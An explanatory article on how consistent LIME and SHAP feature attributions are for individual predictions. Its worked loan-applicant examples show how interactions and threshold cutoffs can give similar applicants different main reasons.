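# Consistency of feature attributions for individual decisions by complex models

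## What a feature attribution is and what it means for attributions to be consistent

A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each input to a predictive model contributed to a single prediction. Lenders, insurers and hospitals use models built from hundreds of decision trees or from neural networks, and nobody can tell why such a model made a prediction just by inspecting it. An attribution gives a short explanation afterwards. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan might learn that her debts lowered her score by 15 points and her income lowered it by 4.

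Two methods for computing feature attributions are widely used. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it. Both methods require only feeding inputs to a model and observing its outputs, although faster versions of SHAP use the model's structure. Attributions are consistent, in the broad sense, if they agree when they should, such as for two similar borrowers or for one borrower whose explanation the lender computes twice.

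### From features to a decision

A feature is one input to the model, such as income or debt ratio. The model turns an applicant's features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that these two stages should be kept separate. A lender may combine an estimated probability of default with costs and expected profits before applying a threshold, so it may lend to a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. People ordinarily use SHAP and LIME to explain the score. The attributions don't include the threshold, so an applicant who just failed and one who just passed can have nearly identical attributions.

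A feature attribution explains the prediction for one applicant, while a description of the whole model might rank the features by how much they matter across all applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters a great deal overall may matter little near a particular case, and vice versa. For example, length of credit history could be the strongest feature in a lender's model and still contribute nothing to the score of someone whose history is of average length.

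### The easy case

In a linear model, the contributions are easy to work out. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 60 points, adds half a point for each thousand of yearly income, and subtracts one point for each percent of income spent on debt payments. The average applicant earns 40,000 and spends 30 percent of it on debt payments, so the average score is 60 + 20 − 30 = 50. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 40.

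An applicant who earns 32,000 and spends 45 percent of it on debt scores 60 + 16 − 45 = 31, and the lender refuses her. Her income is 8,000 below average, and each thousand counts for half a point, so it contributes −4. Her debt ratio is 15 percentage points above average and contributes −15. Adding both contributions to the average score of 50 gives her score of 31.

For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$ the general rule is

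$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j]),$$

the feature's weight times its distance from the average. (When Lundberg and Lee give this rule they print the intercept $b$ as the starting point. The contributions add up to the score only if the starting point is the average prediction, here 50 and not 60.)

The income term stays at −4 whatever the applicant's debts are. In any additive model, where the output is a sum of one term per feature, each term is likewise independent of the other features' values, even if the terms are nonlinear. Complex models generally also contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Giving each feature a single number then requires a rule for dividing up the joint effects, and LIME and SHAP use different rules.

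### How LIME works

The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that even a very crooked function looks fairly straight close up, so a linear model might describe it well near one applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked through what the standard software does with a table of numerical data. For the refused applicant it would go like this:

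1. Cut the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a reference dataset, so that a quarter of the real applicants fall into each.
2. Draw 5,000 artificial applicants, the varied copies. For every feature, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value inside it from a bell curve whose centre and spread match the real data in that bin.
3. Feed each copy to the model and record its score.
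4. Give each copy a weight that falls with the number of features on which it lands outside the real applicant's bin.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores. Its inputs are yes-or-no answers: does this copy share the applicant's income bin, does it share her debt bin, and so on.
6. Read off the coefficients. They are the attribution.

The fitting step solves a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Bigl(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2,\qquad \pi_i=\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{k_i}{2\nu^2}\Bigr).$$

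Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's score for copy $i$, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the copy shares the applicant's bin on feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the number of features on which their bins differ, and $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The last term penalises large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg found its effect negligible with 5,000 copies and the default penalty. The original, more general formulation by Ribeiro and colleagues minimises the misfit near the case plus a penalty for complexity, which lets the user cap the number of features in the explanation.

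The default explanation is much less local than its name implies, because "near" is defined loosely. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default value of $\nu$ as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. With that value in the weight formula, a copy that differs from the applicant on every feature still gets a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, about half that of a copy that matches her on all of them.

If there were very many copies, all with equal weight, LIME's coefficient for income would be the average score of the copies in the applicant's income bin minus the average score of the copies in the other three. For a linear model, this holds however the copies are weighted. Suppose the copies in her bin earn 31,000 on average and the others 43,000. At half a point per 1,000 of income, LIME's figure is then −6, where the distance-from-average rule gave −4. Both figures are correct, but they differ because LIME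 compares her income bracket with the other brackets, while the rule compares her actual income with the average.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own weights, and a feature that the model ignores receives zero, apart from sampling noise. They showed that the attribution depends only on which bins the applicant's feature values fall into, so it stays the same when a value changes within a bin but can change completely when a value crosses into another bin. LIME samples each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between features and can produce combinations that no real applicant has. For models that partition the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that could mislead a reader.

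Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation, which is that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, meaning one that accurately describes what the model does. They suggested measuring how poorly the explanation matches the model on the artificial copies and showing the user the result.

### How SHAP works

SHAP is based on what the model would predict given only some of the applicant's features. Most models cannot accept missing values, so SHAP fills them in from background data, a set of reference cases that is often a sample of past applicants.

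Call the known features a coalition, $S$. To find the coalition's value, keep the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, take all the others from a background case, run the model, and average the result over the whole background set:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the background data and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside the coalition. With nothing known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over the background. With everything known, it is the applicant's actual score.

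For the refused applicant, the score is 50 with nothing known. It is 60 + 16 − 30 = 46 with only her income known, 60 + 20 − 45 = 35 with only her debt ratio known, and 31 with both known. Revealing income first moves the prediction from 50 to 46, and revealing it second moves the prediction from 35 to 31. The change is −4 in either order, so income's SHAP value is −4, the same answer as in the easy case.

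In a model with interactions the order matters, and the Shapley value deals with that by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together. Line the features up in random order, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the prediction moves when feature $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that movement over every possible order:

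$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, for example, a given feature has a 1/3 chance of coming first and a 1/3 chance of coming last, and each of the other two has a 1/6 chance of being the only one before it.

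The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form more than a million coalitions, and each needs an average over the background data. Much SHAP software therefore estimates the answer. One way is to sample orders at random. Another, Kernel SHAP, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. LIME also fits a weighted linear regression, but with very different weights. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly full coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it covers all coalitions. For models made of decision trees, a later method called Tree SHAP computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees.

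### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Much of SHAP's authority comes from a theorem showing that only the Shapley value meets four axioms, or conditions that seem reasonable for any fair division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out these axioms, which are described below in terms of the lender's model.

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average prediction. Nothing is left over.
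- Symmetry: if two features make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither, they receive the same number.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two models' outputs, the attribution is the sum of the two attributions. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its attribution is the average of the trees' attributions.

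The proof of uniqueness starts with simple games in which a certain group of players earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group never affect the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them equal shares of the 1. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity determines each player's share in that game too.

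However, the theorem takes the coalition values $v(S)$ as given and doesn't specify how a lender should define them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several definitions, which all lead to "Shapley values" but can give very different results. It concludes that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as an argument for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined the coalition value by one formula and then, to make it computable, replaced it with the background-data average above, which matches the original formula only if the features are independent.

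Even with the formula settled, the attributions still depend on the choice of background data. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with other people in her town, whose average income is 30,000. Her income of 32,000 is now above average, so it contributes +1 instead of −4, although the model and her score have not changed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask anyone who publishes attributions to report the reference data and the definition of an absent feature. Readers seem to need at least this much, because "income: −4" has no definite meaning without it.

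### Five kinds of agreement

Consistency in attributions matters for two main reasons. First, like cases should be treated alike, and this principle extends naturally from decisions to the reasons for them. If two people with nearly the same finances are refused loans, and one is told the reason was her debts and the other his income, at least one of them has cause to doubt the explanation. Second, people who want to challenge a decision or do better next time have to rely on the reasons given, which lenders in some countries are legally required to provide. If the reasons would have been different on another day, an applicant may spend a year working on the wrong thing. The risk is greater because people seldom check the reasons. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often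 without examining the explanation.

"Consistent" can mean several things, depending on what changes between the two attributions under comparison.

| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | What agreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The case, slightly | Model, method, background data | Similar applicants receive similar attributions |
| Repeat-run agreement | The random draws inside the method | Model, case, method and its settings | A second run returns the same attribution |
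| Agreement between methods | The method, such as SHAP or LIME | Model and case | Both methods point to the same main features |
| Agreement between models | The model, retrained or of another type but about as accurate | Case, method and prediction task | The applicant's main reasons survive a change of model |
| Agreement between social groups | The applicant's group, such as sex or ethnicity | Model, method and, as far as possible, financial circumstances | People in like circumstances hear like reasons |

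Researchers have not settled on names for these. Dembinsky and colleagues, who reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, use "continuity" for the first row and "consistency" for the second. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), also uses "continuity" for similar inputs, but it uses "consistency" for both repeated runs and the comparison of models, where two models that give the same output for every possible input should receive the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues also sorted the tests they found into 41 families, of which 18 directly address faithfulness and only two directly address consistency in their sense.

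Disagreement means different things in different rows. If two runs of one method on one case differ, the method is at fault, because neither the applicant nor the model has changed. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) requires first that identical objects have identical explanations, on the ground that an explanation with a random element cannot be accurate. Its third requirement is stability. The second, that different objects must have different explanations, is harder to accept. If two applicants differ only in a feature that the model ignores, the dummy axiom gives that feature zero for both, and their Shapley values are identical, as they should be.

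In the other rows, a difference may be correct. Two methods may measure different things, as the −4 and the −6 for the same income showed. Two models may also reach similar scores by different routes, in which case faithful explanations must differ. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a proposal that models differing only in their random starting point should receive the same explanations, provided that they follow the same reasoning.

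In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model on ten variables to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from people who had not. The data came from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The four models were about equally accurate. But when the researchers used LIME to explain the predictions for the same person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. LIME could be right about all four models, but the result is still awkward for the person, because the reason she hears depends on a choice of model that had little to do with her.

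A method that gave every applicant the same list would pass every test in the table and explain nothing. Consistency is worth having when an explanation is also faithful, and a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

### The axiom called "consistency"

"Consistency" has one more sense in the SHAP literature. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a different set of conditions from Shapley's, and named one of them consistency. It compares the attributions for a single case under two models, $f$ and $f'$. If the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to every coalition is at least as large in $f'$ as in $f$, then its attribution must also be at least as large in $f'$ as in $f$. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that game theorists call this property monotonicity, which is a better name for it.

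If the lender raises the weight on income from 0.5 to 0.6 points per thousand, the contribution of income rises from 5 to 6 for someone who earns 50,000, which is 10,000 above the average. A method that reported a lower contribution after the change would violate the axiom and mislead, since the same income now adds more points to the score.

Lundberg and Lee's other two conditions were local accuracy, also called efficiency, and missingness, which requires that features absent from the case, such as a blank field on a loan application, get zero attribution. They claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies these two conditions and consistency. Symmetry does not follow from consistency, though they argued that it did and therefore left it out of their conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg,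 2025) works through another in full.

Van Batenburg's version has two features. Either alone raises the prediction by 1, and both together raise it by 3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1.5. A method that always reveals the second feature before the first, instead of averaging over both orders, gives the second feature 1 and the first 2. This method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency as Lundberg and Lee stated them, yet it attributes twice as much to one of two interchangeable features as to the other. Van Batenburg also proves that uniqueness holds once symmetry is restored as a condition and the conditions apply only to the features present in the case.

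The slip does not affect SHAP, which satisfies symmetry anyway, but it weakens an argument used against SHAP's rivals. *Explainable AI for Trees* argues that an older method for decision trees does not average over all orders, so it does not match SHAP and must therefore violate consistency. But the fixed-order method does not average over all orders either, and it violates only symmetry. The claim that the older method violates consistency therefore needs a direct example to support it.

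The consistency axiom compares two models on one applicant, so it doesn't guarantee that similar applicants will receive similar explanations under the same model. Sarpong and Commey therefore list stability as a separate condition, which requires that the distance between two attributions never exceed some fixed multiple of the distance between the two cases. SHAP can satisfy consistency and fail stability. Suppose the lender's model takes off 20 points as soon as the debt ratio passes 40 percent and ignores the ratio otherwise. An applicant at 39.9 percent and another at 40.1 percent will receive SHAP values for debt that are 20 points apart, whatever the background data, and in this case the jump accurately reflects what the model does.

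## Two loan applicants with the same score and different main reasons

When a debt ratio crosses a cutoff in a lender's model, the attribution for debt can jump, as it did for the applicants at 39.9 and 40.1 percent. In a model with interactions, crossing the cutoff can also change the attributions for features whose values have not changed, while the attribution for debt stays at zero. A small constructed model shows how.

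The model uses three yes-or-no features. $A$ is 1 if the applicant has held her job for only a short time. $C$ is 1 if lenders have recently made many inquiries about her credit, as they do when someone applies for several loans. $B$ is 1 if her debt ratio is above 40 percent. The output is a predicted risk of default, so a high number is bad:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5\,[\,BA + (1-B)\,C\,].$$

If the debt ratio is above 40 percent, the prediction depends only on job tenure. Otherwise, it depends only on the inquiries. Every applicant therefore has a predicted risk of either 0.1 or 0.6, and the lender refuses those at 0.6. In the background data, each feature has a 50 percent chance of being 1, independently of the others, so the average prediction is 0.35.

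A woman and a man apply for loans. Both have short job tenure and many recent credit inquiries. Her debt ratio is 41 percent and his is 39 percent. Both score 0.6, and the lender refuses them. Their SHAP values, which for each applicant add up to the 0.25 gap between this score and the average, are as follows.

| | Job tenure | Credit inquiries | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant (41 percent) | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |
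| Second applicant (39 percent) | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0 |

One applicant would learn that the main reason was her short time in the job, and the other would learn that it was his credit inquiries. The two applicants differ only in their debt ratio, which gets an attribution of zero in both cases.

### Why the debt ratio gets zero

For these two applicants, the average predictions with only some features known are:

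| Known features | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tenure | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Inquiries | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Debt ratio | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tenure and debt ratio | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Inquiries and debt ratio | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Tenure and inquiries | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The columns differ in only two rows. Once tenure and debt ratio are known, the first applicant's risk is 0.6 regardless of her inquiries, while the second applicant's risk still depends on his inquiries and averages 0.35.

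With three features there are six orders in which to reveal them. For the first applicant, each feature moves the prediction by these amounts:

| Order | Tenure | Inquiries | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure, inquiries, debt ratio | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Tenure, debt ratio, inquiries | +0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Inquiries, tenure, debt ratio | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Inquiries, debt ratio, tenure | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
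| Debt ratio, tenure, inquiries | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt ratio, inquiries, tenure | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The debt ratio moves the prediction in two of the six orders, and the two movements cancel. It raises the prediction when it comes straight after tenure, because her short tenure then certainly counts, and lowers it when it comes straight after the inquiries, because they turn out not to count.

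In one sense, zero is the right attribution for the first applicant's debt ratio. If it fell from 41 to 39 percent and nothing else changed, her risk would still be 0.6. But the debt ratio determines which of the other two features matters. Longer tenure would lower her risk to 0.1, while fewer inquiries would leave it at 0.6. For the second applicant, these effects are reversed. SHAP still gives the first applicant's inquiries 0.0625, because they matter in coalitions that don't include the debt ratio, so that number is a poor guide to how she could lower her risk.

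The exact zero depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If only 30 percent of the people in the background data had many inquiries, the debt ratio would have an attribution of +0.025 for her and −0.025 for him, which would still be the smallest on both lists.

### Putting a number on an interaction

The Shapley interaction index measures how strongly two features, such as tenure and debt ratio, interact. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the standard definition for a pair of features, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Grabisch and Roubens:

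$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the effect of feature $i$ when $j$ is known minus its effect when $j$ is unknown. The fraction in front weights this difference in an average over the coalitions of other features, as in the ordinary Shapley value.

When the first applicant's inquiries are unknown, revealing her tenure moves the prediction by 0.125 if her debt ratio is also unknown and by 0.25 if it is known, a difference of +0.125. The difference is the same when her inquiries are known, so the index for tenure and debt ratio is +0.125. The same calculation gives −0.125 for inquiries and debt ratio, and 0 for tenure and inquiries.

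The whole pattern is visible if the model is written in terms of distances from the average. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for $A-\tfrac12$, $B-\tfrac12$ and $C-\tfrac12$, so that each is either $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. Then

$$f = 0.35 + 0.25\,a + 0.25\,c + 0.5\,ab - 0.5\,bc.$$

The first two terms after the average are the separate effects of tenure and inquiries, and the last two are the interactions. There is no separate term for the debt ratio. Moving from 41 to 39 percent flips the sign of $b$, so the two interactions trade places:

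| Part of the prediction | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure alone | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Inquiries alone | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Debt ratio alone | 0 | 0 |
| Tenure with debt ratio | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Inquiries with debt ratio | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Tenure with inquiries | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives each feature a single number, so it splits each interaction equally between the two features involved. The first applicant's tenure gets its own 0.125 plus half of its +0.125 interaction with debt ratio, for a total of 0.1875. Her inquiries get their own 0.125 plus half of their −0.125 interaction with debt ratio, for a total of 0.0625. Her debt ratio gets the other half of each interaction, and the two halves sum to zero.

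The same rule holds for any model. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that the choice of coalition values breaks a model's prediction into one term $f_S$ for every set of features $S$, and that the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f_i+\frac12\sum_{j} f_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk}+\dots+\frac1d f_{1\dots d},$$

where the sums run over the other features. A pair divides its interaction in two, a trio divides its interaction in three, and so on. They point out that a feature can therefore get zero while taking part in several interactions with different signs, which is exactly the position of the debt ratio here.

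They also note that nobody can tell from a set of Shapley values whether a model contains interactions. For example, the additive model $0.1 + 0.375A + 0.125C$ matches the lender's model in its average prediction (0.35), the first applicant's risk (0.6) and her SHAP values (0.1875, 0.0625 and 0). Yet having few inquiries would lower her risk to 0.475 in the additive model and would not change it in the lender's.

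The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, and some researchers dispute it. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) consider a refused loan applicant who opens a checking account and repairs her credit history. Part of the improvement in her score occurs only when she makes both changes. They argue that if this joint effect appears only once she has the account, more than half of it should be attributed to the account. Their method tracks the score along a path from the old profile to the new one and divides the joint effect accordingly. On the German Credit dataset, a common test set of loan applications, this changed the ranking of the features in 12.3 percent of cases. So even people who agree on the size of an interaction can disagree about the main reason.

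### An additive model gives both applicants the same reasons

Suppose the lender used $0.1 + 0.25A + 0.25C$ instead. Both applicants would again score 0.6 against an average of 0.35, and SHAP would give each of them 0.125 for tenure and 0.125 for inquiries. Crossing 40 percent would change nothing, because the debt ratio isn't in the model. If the lender added a separate term for the debt ratio, crossing 40 percent would change only that term.

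Bordt and von Luxburg proved that SHAP recovers each term of any additive model, minus that term's average, whatever the term's shape. This holds for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features from background data, even if the features are correlated, but the version that uses conditional averages needs the features to be independent. They also trained an additive model on census data about travel and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. The SHAP values for the feature they plotted fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

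This makes additive models attractive to a lender who has to state reasons, and the loss of accuracy may be small. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model on four datasets with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases. The additive models did fairly well, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier contained a great deal of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. A lender's model can therefore contain interactions that complicate the explanations without improving the predictions.

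### What LIME reports for the same two people

LIME's answer depends on how wide a neighbourhood it uses. Each feature has only two values here, so before any weighting half of the artificial copies match the applicant on a given feature. The weights favour copies that match, which raises the weighted share of matching copies to

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}},$$

where $\nu$ is the width of the neighbourhood. A very wide neighbourhood gives $q=0.5$, and a very narrow one brings $q$ close to 1.

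With very many copies and no penalty on large coefficients, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for LIME again reduces to a difference between average scores, but the averages are now weighted. The coefficient for tenure is the average for the copies that match on tenure minus the average for those that don't. For the first applicant, matching on tenure adds 0.5 to a copy's score if the copy also has a debt ratio above 40 percent, and adds nothing otherwise. A share $q$ of the copies has such a debt ratio, so the coefficient is $0.5q$. The inquiries affect the score only in the remaining copies, so their coefficient is $0.5(1-q)$. The debt ratio gets zero again, because matching on it raises the scores of copies with short tenure exactly as much as it lowers the scores of those with many inquiries.

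| Neighbourhood | $q$ | First applicant: tenure, inquiries | Second applicant: tenure, inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Default width for three features | 0.56 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.28 |
| Narrower | 0.75 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.375 |
| Extremely narrow | near 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

At $q=0.75$, LIME's figures are exactly twice SHAP's because LIME's comparison group, people with long tenure, is twice as far away as SHAP's average applicant. At the default width, the two applicants get nearly the same explanation, and a lender who rounded to one decimal place would report 0.3 and 0.2 for both, in opposite order.

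A very wide neighbourhood seems best for giving similar people similar reasons, but it is the least informative about these two applicants. An extremely narrow one shows what would happen if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. The first applicant's risk would fall by 0.5 with longer tenure and would not fall with fewer inquiries. Widening the neighbourhood mixes in people on the other side of the cutoff, for whom the model works differently.

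In practice, a user can't choose a tiny neighbourhood, because the standard software includes a small penalty that pushes every coefficient to zero once almost no weight is left on the copies that differ from the applicant. Results at intermediate widths can also be erratic. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a model of wine quality at many widths and found a coefficient that changed sign, so whether the same property counted for or against the same wine depended on the width.

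The two applicants with debt ratios of 41 and 39 percent are similar but get different reasons, and the difference accurately reflects how the model works. It would count as a defect of SHAP under a measure of stability, because a small change in one feature reverses the order of the other two. Anyone who objects to the reversal should object to the model. It may well be unreasonable for a lender to ignore credit inquiries at 41 percent and rely on them entirely at 39, but an explanation method that smoothed over the switch would make this harder to discover.

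### The Titanic example

Gosiewska and Biecek described this problem in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2020, first released in 2019). They trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. For a 2-year-old boy travelling in second class, the model predicted a 96.4 percent chance of survival. They then revealed his features in two different orders and recorded how many percentage points each feature moved the prediction.

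| Order | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |

In the first order, second class counts slightly against him because most second-class passengers were adults, and the men among them usually died. In the second order, class comes after the information that he is a small boy, and being in second class rather than third then helps him a great deal. Age and class together contribute 74.6 points in both orders, so only the split between them differs. SHAP averages over all the orders and gives 24 points to class and 41 to age, which hides this difference.

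Gosiewska and Biecek proposed iBreakDown, a method that looks for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and reports each such pair as a single item. The boy's explanation then has one entry for sex and one for age and class together. This avoids splitting the interaction arbitrarily between age and class, but the combined entry doesn't distinguish the interaction from their separate effects.

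They also report that LIME and SHAP disagree about the boy, with opposite signs for all three features. This evidence seems weaker, because LIME's figure for being male is +0.41, which would implausibly mean that being male favoured survival on the Titanic. All three signs would match SHAP's if the LIME figures were contributions towards death rather than survival.

To find out how common interactions are, they explained 50 predictions from each of four models on each of 28 datasets, for a total of 5,600 explanations. They report interactions in about 71 percent of these, but their published counts for each dataset and model add up to 2,036, or 36 percent. One of the four models was additive by design, yet their method still reported interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations for that model, which they attribute to correlations in the data. The share for the other three models is 44 percent,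 which is still far too high for a lender to assume that its own model has no interactions.

### Six ways a feature can act

A list of interactions shows which features depend on each other, but it may not show how. *TN-SHAP-G* repeats the usual reading, in which a positive interaction means that two features reinforce each other and a negative one means that they are redundant. The first applicant's inquiries and debt ratio have a negative interaction, but they aren't redundant in the ordinary sense, because they carry different information. The interaction is negative because the number of inquiries has no effect on the score when the debt ratio is high.

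Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, illustrates the ambiguity with two cases. In the first, a model outputs 1 if either of two features is high, and both are high, so each is enough without the other. In the second, a model outputs 1 only if both features are high, but only the first is, so the first has no effect without the second. If each feature is high half the time in the background data, the interaction is −0.25 in both cases.

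Oh's method tries to separate such cases by running the model on four mixtures of the applicant and a background case, and averaging over many background cases. For the first applicant's tenure, the four states and their average predictions are:

1. The applicant as she is: 0.6.
2. The applicant with her tenure replaced by the background case's: 0.35.
3. The background case with only its tenure replaced by hers: 0.475.
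4. The background case as it is: 0.35.

The effect of her tenure in context is 0.25, the difference between the first two states. Its standalone effect is 0.125, the difference between the last two. The interaction component is the effect in context minus the standalone effect, which is also 0.125. The effect of her other features without her tenure is the second state minus the fourth, which is 0. Oh uses these quantities to assign each feature one of six labels.

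| Label | How the feature acts |
|---|---|
| Inactive | It has no effect worth mentioning, alone or in context |
| Standalone | It has about the same effect alone and in context |
| Amplified | The other features strengthen its effect |
| Redundant | Its effect shrinks in context, and the other features produce much of the same effect without it |
| Gated | Its effect shrinks in context, and the other features do not make up for it |
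| Reversed | Its effect changes direction in context |

Under Oh's default thresholds, the first applicant's tenure is amplified and her inquiries are redundant, while the second applicant's tenure is redundant and her inquiries are amplified. Calling the first applicant's inquiries "redundant" is debatable, since her debt ratio removes their effect, but her tenure and debt ratio do produce the full risk without them. The debt ratio is labeled inactive for both applicants because its effect is zero both alone and in context. Oh also reports the average size of the interaction, ignoring sign, which is 0.125 for the debt ratio. A user who looked only at the labels would miss this.

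The pattern looks much the same in a fitted model. Oh trained a random forest to predict medical insurance charges from 1,338 records and explained 50 test cases. For the smokers among them, smoking alone added about 18,800 dollars on average. The interaction component depended on body-mass index (weight relative to height) and changed sign at 30, the usual threshold for obesity. It averaged +7,198 dollars for smokers at 30 or above and −8,804 dollars for those below 30. With this interaction included, smoking added roughly 26,000 dollars to predicted charges for smokers at 30 or above and 10,000 dollars for those below.

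Two smokers, one with a body-mass index of 29 and the other with 31, would get quite different explanations of how smoking affected their premiums. To check the method, Oh switched each person's smoking status and recorded the change in the prediction. These changes correlated at 0.96 with the effects in context, so the method seems to describe this model accurately. The obese group contained only seven people, so the exact amounts deserve little weight.

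Oh also asked whether equal SHAP values imply equal roles. Using random forests trained on four datasets, he compared pairs of entries (an entry is one feature of one case) whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 percent. The role labels differed in 45 percent of the pairs for insurance charges, 51 percent for both wine quality and bicycle rentals, and 57 percent for California house prices. Even when both entries concerned the same feature, the labels differed in 36 percent of the pairs. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted alone in one and was amplified in the other.

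Oh calculated these percentages after leaving out inactive features and uncertain labels, which made up about three quarters of the entries. The labels also depend on how small an effect must be to count as negligible. In tests on known functions, labels from fitted models matched the correct ones 95 percent of the time at the default threshold, but only 60 to 70 percent at a much stricter one. Still, a second result supports the same conclusion. An algorithm that guessed the label from the SHAP value alone was right 37 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 47 percent of the time.

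The amount of interaction varies a lot between datasets. Across six types of model, Oh found an active interaction for 78 to 90 percent of the entries in the house-price data, where location features work jointly, but for only about 10 percent in a dataset on personal income. Applicants with nearly the same circumstances are presumably much more likely to get different reasons from a model in which interactions are as common as in the house-price data.

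### The cost of reporting interactions

A lender could avoid the problem by reporting the interactions too. The first applicant would then get the six numbers in her column above. With 20 features and their 190 pairs, the list would have 210 numbers. Interactions among three features would add another 1,140, and the full breakdown has more than a million terms.

The higher terms are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial checkerboard-shaped functions, whose output depends only on several features jointly. With enough background samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed nonexistent effects of single features and small groups of features. An applicant could then receive a reason that comes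 only from estimation error.

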